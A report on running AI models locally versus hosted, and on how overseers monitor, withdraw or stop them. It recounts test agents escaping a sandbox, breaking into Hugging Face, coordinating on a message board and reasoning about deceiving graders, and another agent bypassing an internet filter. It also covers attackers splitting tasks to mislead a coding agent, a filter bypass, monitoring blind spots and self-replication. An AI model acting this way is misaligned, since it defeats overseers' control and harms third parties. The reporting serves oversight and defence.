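These data end in August 2025, but later results suggest a similar or shorter lag. By April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release, Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5's medium reasoning setting on the Intelligence Index, and Gemma 4 31B had matched its low setting. In early June only two companies had a model that scored above 50, and in August Qwen3.8 27B scored 52.

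In a separate comparison, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models of any size lag behind the best models of any kind, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its previous analysis, and the average gap was 8 points on the index.

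The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. If its best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

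The four-month figure has little relevance to laptops, because the best open-weight models are generally far too large to run on them. It is more relevant to hardware installed in a vehicle or a container.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked instead what share of people's questions a local model could answer. They gave over 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, about a million standalone questions. Half came from real ChatGPT conversations and nearly all the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. For 88.7 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave a successful answer. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on about 71 per cent, up from 23 per cent for the best local model of 2023.

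The higher figure assumes that somebody always knows which of the 20 models to ask. Luck also inflates it. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, such as MMLU-Pro, if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would answer correctly 88 per cent of the time. The models weren't guessing at random, but the total includes more lucky hits as the number of models grows.

The chat results are also a poor measure of the distance to the frontier. A local model succeeded if another model judged its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. By this measure gpt-oss-120b scored about 89 per cent and GPT-5 82, which suggests that the test barely distinguishes between strong models. On the reasoning problems, which have known answers, GPT-5 led by 83 per cent to 65. Results also varied by subject, with the local models together successfully answering over 93 per cent of questions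 in creative fields but only 60 per cent in architecture and engineering.

A local model may be good enough for most of what people ask a chatbot and still be half a year or more behind the frontier.

### Long tasks

Models with similar scores on benchmarks of short questions can perform very differently as agents. Suppose one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another 98 per cent. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model completes 37 per cent of tasks and the second 13 per cent. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but a model that is worse at noticing them falls further behind.

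Slowness is a more certain drawback. Qwen3.8 27B took 28.8 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, running in a data centre at 64 tokens a second. If it spent most of that time generating tokens, the same task would take about an hour and a half on Willison's laptop. The model also reasons at great length by default. Willison found that it used up an 8,192-token limit reasoning about even mundane requests. Users can reduce the reasoning effort, but the model's Progress Index score falls by 13 points at the medium setting and 20 at the low one.

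A large site can also use more computing power on a hard problem, for instance by running many attempts in parallel and keeping the best. A laptop already busy with one attempt has to run the others later or run them all more slowly.

A small model can sometimes outscore a frontier model on agent tasks. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on these tasks and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46, even though Qwen recalled far fewer facts. But GPT-5 was eight months old by then, and newer frontier models were well ahead of it.

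Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, on two machines to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the model. An M4 Max running a compressed copy completed 37.5 per cent of 80 command-line tasks, and a server with eight H100s completed 39.7 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. The M4 Max took about eleven times as long. The experiment, which they describe as a sanity check, didn't include a closed frontier model.

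Artificial Analysis has since moved its Intelligence Index towards long tasks. Its *Comparison of Models* lists nine tests in the current version, including several in which a model works as an agent. Qwen3.8 27B now scores 20, which can't be compared with its 52 in August because the tests are different.

### An offline model for soldiers

Small models do best on narrow jobs. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a model for soldiers that runs on the user's own device without a network connection. Its developers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, further on military material. They say the result matches GPT-5 on military tasks, and they list battlefield medicine, vehicle maintenance and synthesising military plans among its uses. They accept that it may be worse at other things, such as imitating Elizabethan prose.

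The claim is broadly plausible, but it comes from the product's maker. The underlying model, gpt-oss-20b, is well behind GPT-5 on general tests. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5. Specialised training can close much of this kind of gap on familiar tasks, but a buyer can infer little from that about performance on unfamiliar ones.

EdgeRunner also makes up for limited knowledge with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a library of documents stored on the device and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so the model can use a repair procedure it never learned. This works as long as the library contains the answer and the search finds it. A device with 8 GB of memory can have a very large library, because the documents stay in ordinary storage until the software needs them.

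### Splitting the work with a large site

An installation with a network connection can use a program called a router to give easy or urgent requests to the local model and send the rest to a large site.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million requests to a system that sends each one to either a small local model or a large remote one. Four small models ran on M4 Max machines, and the large model, Qwen3-235B, ran on data-centre chips. A perfect router would have kept 80.7 per cent of requests local and used 80 per cent less energy than sending everything to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time would have saved 64 per cent of the energy and 59 per cent of the cost.

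Most of this saving comes from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge, and an operator could also run those in the data centre. On identical models, an M4 Max needed 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy per correct answer as a B200, even when the B200 handled one request at a time. The simulated data centre also gained less from batching than DeepSeek's service did. It handled 16 requests at once per chip, while DeepSeek's service handled nearly 90. Privacy and offline use are better reasons than energy saving to run a model locally.

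The simulation's results are also optimistic because every misrouted request goes to the large model, so the user still receives a good answer. A real router will sometimes send a hard question to the local model, and the user will get a wrong answer without any sign that a better one was available.

A slow link is enough for text, since even a poor satellite connection can carry a 5,000-token conversation (about 20 kilobytes) in a few seconds.

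If the link fails, a system that routes whole requests keeps working, but only with its local model. In the simulation, about a fifth of requests needed the large model, and these would tend to be the hard ones. The software can hold them until the connection returns, which works for a long report but not for a medical emergency. It can also let the local model try, but it should then tell the user, because a weak model's wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. The local model has to be able to handle any request that can't wait.

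Other arrangements split the work of producing each reply between the device and the data centre. In speculative decoding, a small local model drafts several tokens at a time and the large model checks them in one pass. If the connection drops, the local model can continue alone, but the quality of its output is lower. An operator can also put some of a model's layers on the device and the rest in a data centre, but then neither part can produce a reply alone, so the system stops working if the connection drops.

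## What can overseers see of a model in use?

A developer that hosts its own model can record what users ask, what the model writes and which tools it uses, unless a contract or encryption prevents it. On an offline machine, only the local administrator can record this. The main advantage of central hosting is that the developer can compare requests from many users, because a single request rarely reveals its purpose. Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them in time, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

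### A request to a hosted model

Suppose an employee of an engineering firm asks a hosted model to find out which of the firm's servers run outdated software. The model is an agent that can run commands on the firm's network. The task is routine maintenance if the servers actually belong to the firm, but it could be the first step of a break-in if they belong to someone else.

For each request, the developer usually has the account holder's name and payment details, the network address the request came from and the time. Heim and colleagues list similar records for companies that rent out computing, and note that customers can fake much of this information. Someone using a stolen login will also look like the real account holder.

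Programs called classifiers then sort the request and the model's output into categories such as harmless or dangerous. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the service can pass a flagged question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

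Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. The developer can have another model check this text for signs of deception or attempts to bypass security controls.

The model examines the servers by sending commands to a program on the employee's computer. The program runs them and returns the results. The developer can see the commands and results, but not anything else that happens on the firm's network. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, customers can have a second model review risky commands before they run. According to OpenAI, the second model either blocks a command or asks the user to confirm it.

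The developer may store a conversation after it ends. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and output for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check them for harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule also applies when customers use these models through other companies' cloud services.

If the developer rents its hardware, the cloud company also has records of which machines the developer has hired and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Some cloud companies also record how busy each chip is. None of these records would reveal the employee's request. Heim and colleagues judge that the billing data is very hard or impossible to falsify, but that a customer could disguise the power and network patterns with some loss of performance.

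### The same request offline

Now suppose the firm runs an open-weight model on its own server, with no outside connection.

| What an overseer could observe | Hosted by the developer | Offline at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Developer | Administrator, if users log in separately |
| Classifier results | Developer | Administrator, if anyone has installed classifiers |
| Stored conversations | Developer or customer, depending on the contract | Administrator, if logging is on |
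| Patterns across accounts | Developer, across many customers | Administrator, among local users only |
| Written reasoning | Developer | Administrator |
| Commands and results | Developer and customer | Administrator |
| Power and hardware use | Cloud company | Administrator |

The administrator could learn more about this request than the developer of a hosted model could. The servers the model is examining are on the same network, so the administrator can check who owns them and what the commands did. But nobody outside the firm can see any of this, and the firm can choose not to keep records. If one person owns the machine and is its only user, there is no independent overseer.

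Offline classifiers also go out of date. When a developer finds a new kind of misuse, it can improve the classifiers on its own service for every customer, but an offline installation gets the improvement only when someone brings it in. An inspector who visits can read the logs but may be unable to tell whether the administrator has deleted some of them. Attested hardware might reduce this problem.

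### Why one request is not enough

Suppose a classifier marks 1 per cent of an ordinary customer's requests as suspicious and 3 per cent of an attacker's. A single mark is weak evidence of an attack, since ordinary customers are far more common. After 1,000 requests, the ordinary customer will have about 10 marks and the attacker about 30. If the developer investigates every account with at least 25 marks, it will catch about 85 per cent of such attackers and fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary customers. Real customers vary more than this, and a security company's legitimate work might attract more marks than an attacker's.

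If the attacker spreads the same requests over 50 accounts, each account sends only 20, and more than half of the accounts have no marks. The developer then has to work out that the accounts belong together, for instance from payment details or similar wording in the requests.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it stores conversations because checking each one separately and then discarding it isn't enough when misuse extends over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI adds in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that a fault in an agent may show only over a whole task, for example if the agent carries on after the user has told it to stop.

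A developer could delete the text and keep only the marks, which would be enough for the count above. But it couldn't then check whether a mark was a mistake, or search old conversations for a kind of misuse it has only just learned to recognise. It is less clear how long it needs to keep the conversations. Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period" but doesn't claim that this has to be 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out.

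### An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and calls it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

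The operators' software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators misled the model about the purpose of the work. The software tracked the whole attack, so the agents lacked the wider context.

The overall pattern was much more revealing. Anthropic says that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. Thousands of requests came in at the busiest times, at several operations a second, far faster than people could have worked. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information. Anthropic concluded from the speed, number and pattern of requests that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Over ten days, its staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and alerted victims and the authorities.

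Central monitoring worked in this case, but only after the group had got into some of its targets. The account is also Anthropic's own, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude, not any work done with other models.

The case doesn't show how often such monitoring succeeds. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, but the number of attackers it missed is unknown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations the company disrupted in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to WDBO, these are the company's most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

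### OpenAI's slow detection of its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, where they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and administered the environment, so neither a customer's privacy nor a separate administrator limited what it could see. Even so, OpenAI didn't discover that its agents might be responsible until a week after the attack ended.

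| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced unusual network activity to a cyber test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and blocked the faults they had found |
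| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in the same kind of test |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Different people had seen parts of the problem, but nobody had put them together.

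The link to Hugging Face came from comparing two companies' records. Responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, and it says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. But OpenAI is judging with hindsight, and staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July but didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish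 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI also asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). None of the three alerts in the table falls within those dates, so the public account of how staff handled the alerts comes largely from OpenAI. A developer that invites outside inspectors can limit what they examine, unless the law gives the inspectors wider powers.

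### False alarms and missing reasoning

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day, of which 100 belong to serious attacks. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will produce 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the service would need over 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Developers therefore have to let software settle most cases, or combine several signs of an attack before they involve a person.

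False alarms can also obstruct defenders, since studying an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. According to The Record, Hugging Face's security team complained that safety filters blocked some of its work when it tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack.

Reading a model's chain of thought can help overseers distinguish an attack from legitimate work, but only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, as OpenAI's agents did. Penalising a model in training for writing about cheating might teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. More capable models might also need fewer written steps for the same task. In either case, overseers would still see the model's commands and their results, but might not see why it ran them.

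### Privacy and customer-held logs

When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, it overrode agreements with some business customers to store none of their data. Many of those customers objected. Companies in regulated industries have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. To let Anthropic store such material, they had to notify their own customers and revise contracts.

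Individuals also tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger to read. OpenAI argues that conversations with AI deserve protection similar to legal privilege. It would still allow automated monitoring for serious misuse, and human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life.

Anthropic has responded to business customers by letting them keep the logs. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company began rolling out an early version of this system in November 2026. Prompts and output stay in the customer's cloud storage for 30 days, and the customer holds the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a possible attack, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives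 an alert but can't access the conversation.

OpenAI has designed a similar system, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and the customer can decide whether to share more. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

These systems are most useful when the customer is the victim, for example if someone has stolen its login or its own agent is doing damage. The customer's security staff know what normal work looks like and have permission to read the conversations. They also have to handle the alerts that Anthropic's staff would otherwise have handled.

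If the customer is the attacker, it will presumably ignore the alert. The developer can still restrict the account, but will find it harder to tell whether the alert is real without seeing the conversation. Investigators may also struggle to trace a campaign that uses stolen logins from several companies, since they can compare the alerts but not the conversations that triggered them.

Until the new system is ready for eligible organisations, Anthropic lets them use its Fable models for internal work and stores nothing from that use. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can search the conversations for patterns later.

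OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts and output from itself even while its models process them, according to Metz. Any safety checks on the content would then have to run inside the protected system. Tetali, who leads work on such systems at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attested hardware could allow strong checks without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are a particular concern for privacy because a new version of the scanning software could look for different things.

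### Models that people run themselves

Outsiders can sometimes find a self-run model when its owner has connected it to the internet. For example, some people run language models on their own hardware with an open-source program called Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some owners make it available to other computers, deliberately or by accident.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 hosts accounted for three-quarters of all sightings.

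The scans showed which models a host offered and what those models could do. Just over 48 per cent of hosts advertised the ability to use tools, which can include running code or controlling other software. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions that removed the model's safety restrictions. The researchers couldn't classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method, which makes it harder to find out who is responsible for them.

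SentinelLABS warns that attackers could use unprotected hosts to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, without a developer's abuse team watching. The survey shows how much opportunity there is for such misuse, but scanning from outside can't reveal what people ask the models. It also misses every model that can't be reached from the internet, including all air-gapped ones, so the true number of self-run models is unknown and probably much higher than the survey's count.

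Most of the models in the survey were small, and the most common families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, are well behind the best open-weight models of late 2026. Laptops can now run models that roughly match the leading ones of mid-2025 on general tests. An attacker might therefore be able to do some of GTG-1002's work on private hardware, more slowly and probably less reliably, but without the model's developer having any record of it.

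## Can a running model be stopped or withdrawn?

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every customer within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. An offline model keeps running until somebody reaches the machine, and nobody can recall open weights. When a model has many copies, stopping nearly all of them is much easier than stopping every one.

### From a banned account to a power cut

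Most interventions leave the model running, and cutting the power is the last resort. The developer can slow down one user's account, remove a feature such as web access from it, or ban it. It can change a filter so that the service refuses certain requests from all users. It can also replace the model, typically by sending requests to an older version, or shut off access to it while the same machines continue to serve other models.

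For a hosted model, the side effects grow roughly in that order. The times are rough estimates.

| Intervention | Time to take effect | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or ban a user | Minutes | Colleagues who share the account |
| Change a filter | Minutes for an existing filter, days or weeks to train a new one | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Replace the model | Minutes to hours if the other model is already running | Products that customers tested only with the old model |
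| Close access | Minutes to hours | Every product that depends on the model |
| Cut the power | Seconds to hours | Everything else at the site |

Cutting the power to a data centre may not take a model out of service. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so disconnecting one from the grid doesn't necessarily stop its chips. If the operator runs copies elsewhere, it can send users' requests to those instead. A state that cut off one data centre might only slow the service, while stopping the work of every other company that rented machines there.

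None of these steps undoes what a model has already done. If an agent has started a program on a customer's server or copied a file to another company's machine, that program or file is still there after the agent stops.

In other arrangements, different people can withdraw the model, and it usually takes longer.

| Arrangement | Who can withdraw the model | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
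| Developer-run data centres | Developer, sometimes on a state's orders | Hours | Customers' products that use the model |
| Third party's cloud | Cloud company, usually at the developer's request | Hours | The same, for that cloud's customers |
| Sealed installation | Customer | Minutes for the customer, days or weeks for an outsider | The customer's work with the model |
| Container or vehicle rack | Crew, or a central office when there is a link | Minutes for the crew, the next contact for the office | Whatever the unit supports |
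| Phone or drone | Owner, or the manufacturer through an update | Days to months, and some devices never update | Features that use the model |
| Open weights | Each holder, for its own copy | No date by which all copies stop | Only what relies on that copy |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone.

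The order came after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that the government hadn't objected.

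Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes from a copy, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either version to any country or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction.

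Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and confidentially. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A name, a payment card and a network address don't establish citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one account may pass on requests from thousands of employees and from the business's own customers. Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening only by shutting out everyone.

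In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, when the script got its first error. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Willison's log covers only his own account, and Anthropic probably needed much of the delay to read the letter and decide what to do.

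Anthropic's other models kept running, but the shutdown interrupted any product that relied on the two suspended models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists sales platforms, programming tools and automated workflows among the systems that might call them, sometimes because a company had set its software to use the newest model automatically. Switching to Opus 4.8 could keep such a system running, but the law firm warns that a company might first have to retest the system or check what it had promised customers.

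The suspension took Mythos away from security firms that had only just begun to use it. Anthropic had opened the model to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and many were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg that the suspension shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. She also warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards less transparent ways of getting the work done. On 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg's report doesn't quantify the harm, and the complaints came from people who wanted the models back.

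Whether the suspension hindered attackers depends on how serious Amazon's discovery was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the discovery made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the weakness was narrow and exposed minor, already known software flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, an attacker could have used another model. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. Once the weights are public, a government cannot withdraw a model by writing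 to its developer.

Access came back in stages. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer.

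It returned with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The filter also flags more harmless programming requests than before. In effect, Anthropic and the government replaced a complete shutdown with two milder interventions. These took two and a half weeks to arrange, whereas the shutdown had taken less than five hours.

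The order's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say Anthropic has released the model to them. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train an imitation. But export rules on releases to foreigners within the United States already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face and says it fits weights best, though a control on weights alone wouldn't affect ordinary users of a hosted model.

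Anthropic complied with the order on the first evening, although it disagreed. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A state with authority over a developer can therefore have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide before any court rules on whether the order is lawful, and users' own governments have no say. A milder approach is to restrict a model before many people depend on it. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

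### OpenAI's pauses

Developers can also stop their own systems before any customer is involved. In August 2026, after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

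A wider pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got round a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests.

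OpenAI could do all this on its own authority, without finding any copies or persuading customers to give up a product. The drawback was mostly delay, which is considerable for a company racing its competitors. OpenAI also decides when a pause ends, and in July it had resumed its cyber tests only days before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Copies on other people's machines

If Anthropic's customers had been running Fable 5 on their own premises, closing access to Anthropic's servers would not have stopped them from using it. The government could have ordered American customers to switch their copies off, but it would have had to rely on each one to comply. It would have had less power over customers abroad.

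The person in charge of an offline machine can easily stop the model, but an outsider has to send someone or wait for the next update. Anthropic, for instance, has no off switch for its models inside sealed military networks. If a technician brings updates every 90 days and a developer discovers a dangerous fault at a random point in between, the faulty model will run for another 45 days on average. Special visits would be quicker, but a developer with five teams, each able to deal with one site a day, would need 20 days to visit 100 sites. The customer also has to let the teams in. A licence that expires unless somebody renews it could stop a machine that nobody visits, although it might also stop one that people urgently need.

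A phone manufacturer can remove or replace a model through an update, but some owners postpone updates and some phones sit unused. The manufacturer may never learn how many phones still hold the old model.

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has it. The developer can take down the download page, publish a safer version and ask cloud companies to stop offering the old one. This could reduce use considerably, since much of the computing power is in a few companies' data centres. But private copies keep working, and anyone who has one can make more copies or remove any filters the developer supplied with the model.

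Publishing weights is irreversible, unlike opening a hosted service. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can add a filter to its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If it has published the weights, it can only warn people. Any test that might change the developer's decision has to come before publication.

### The chance of stopping every copy

Suppose that an attempt to stop a copy succeeds with probability *r*, and that success or failure at one copy has no bearing on the others. The probability of stopping all *n* copies is then:

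*probability of stopping all copies = r^n*

| Number of copies | If each attempt is 99% reliable | If each attempt is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If each of 100 copies has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down, an average of one copy survives. That would be an excellent result for a faulty translation model, but it could be a serious failure if the surviving copy belongs to a criminal group or can spread by itself.

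Repeating an attempt to stop a model helps if failures are due to chance, such as a dropped connection. If each attempt is 99 per cent reliable for each of 100 copies, the probability of stopping them all is 37 per cent after one attempt and 99 per cent after two independent attempts, because each copy then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of still running. A second attempt helps little if an administrator has hidden the machine.

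The formula does not hold when failures have a common cause, as they often do. If one central command reaches every copy and works either everywhere or nowhere, the probability of stopping all 100 copies is 99 per cent, but in the other 1 per cent of cases all 100 keep running. Most real systems would be somewhere in between. If the central command fails everywhere 0.5 per cent of the time, and ordinary local faults account for the rest of the 1 per cent failure rate, the probability of a complete stop is about 60 per cent. A hosted service is close to the single-command case, even if it has hundreds of installations.

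Dependence between attempts can also make a complete stop less likely. If a team has time to visit only 99 of the 100 sites and chooses them at random, each site has a 99 per cent chance of a visit, but one copy always keeps running. Early visits may also warn the remaining administrators, giving them time to move or copy the weights. If each attempt is 99 per cent reliable, the probability of stopping all 100 copies can therefore be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent, depending on how the failures are related.

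### A model that has copied itself

The calculation also assumes the number of copies stays the same. A model acting as an agent might copy itself to new machines while people shut down the old ones.

An agent can put a small program on another company's computer and have it send requests to the model in the developer's data centre. That program stops working when the developer closes access. If the agent has also copied the weights and found hardware to run them, the new copy can keep running after access is closed. The weights of Mistral Large 4 take up about 1,050 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under two and a half hours.

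Evaluations of replication usually test the steps separately, in controlled conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) covers obtaining weights, money and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best models of early 2025 could often rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights out of poorly protected systems. They had more trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that ran reliably. Models have become much more capable since then, so those difficulties are weak evidence about current ones. A model that passes every step separately might still fail to combine them, and the tests don't show that any model would try to replicate without instructions.

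RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what a government could do if AI replication got out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote that report, examined technical responses in a separate paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and considers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

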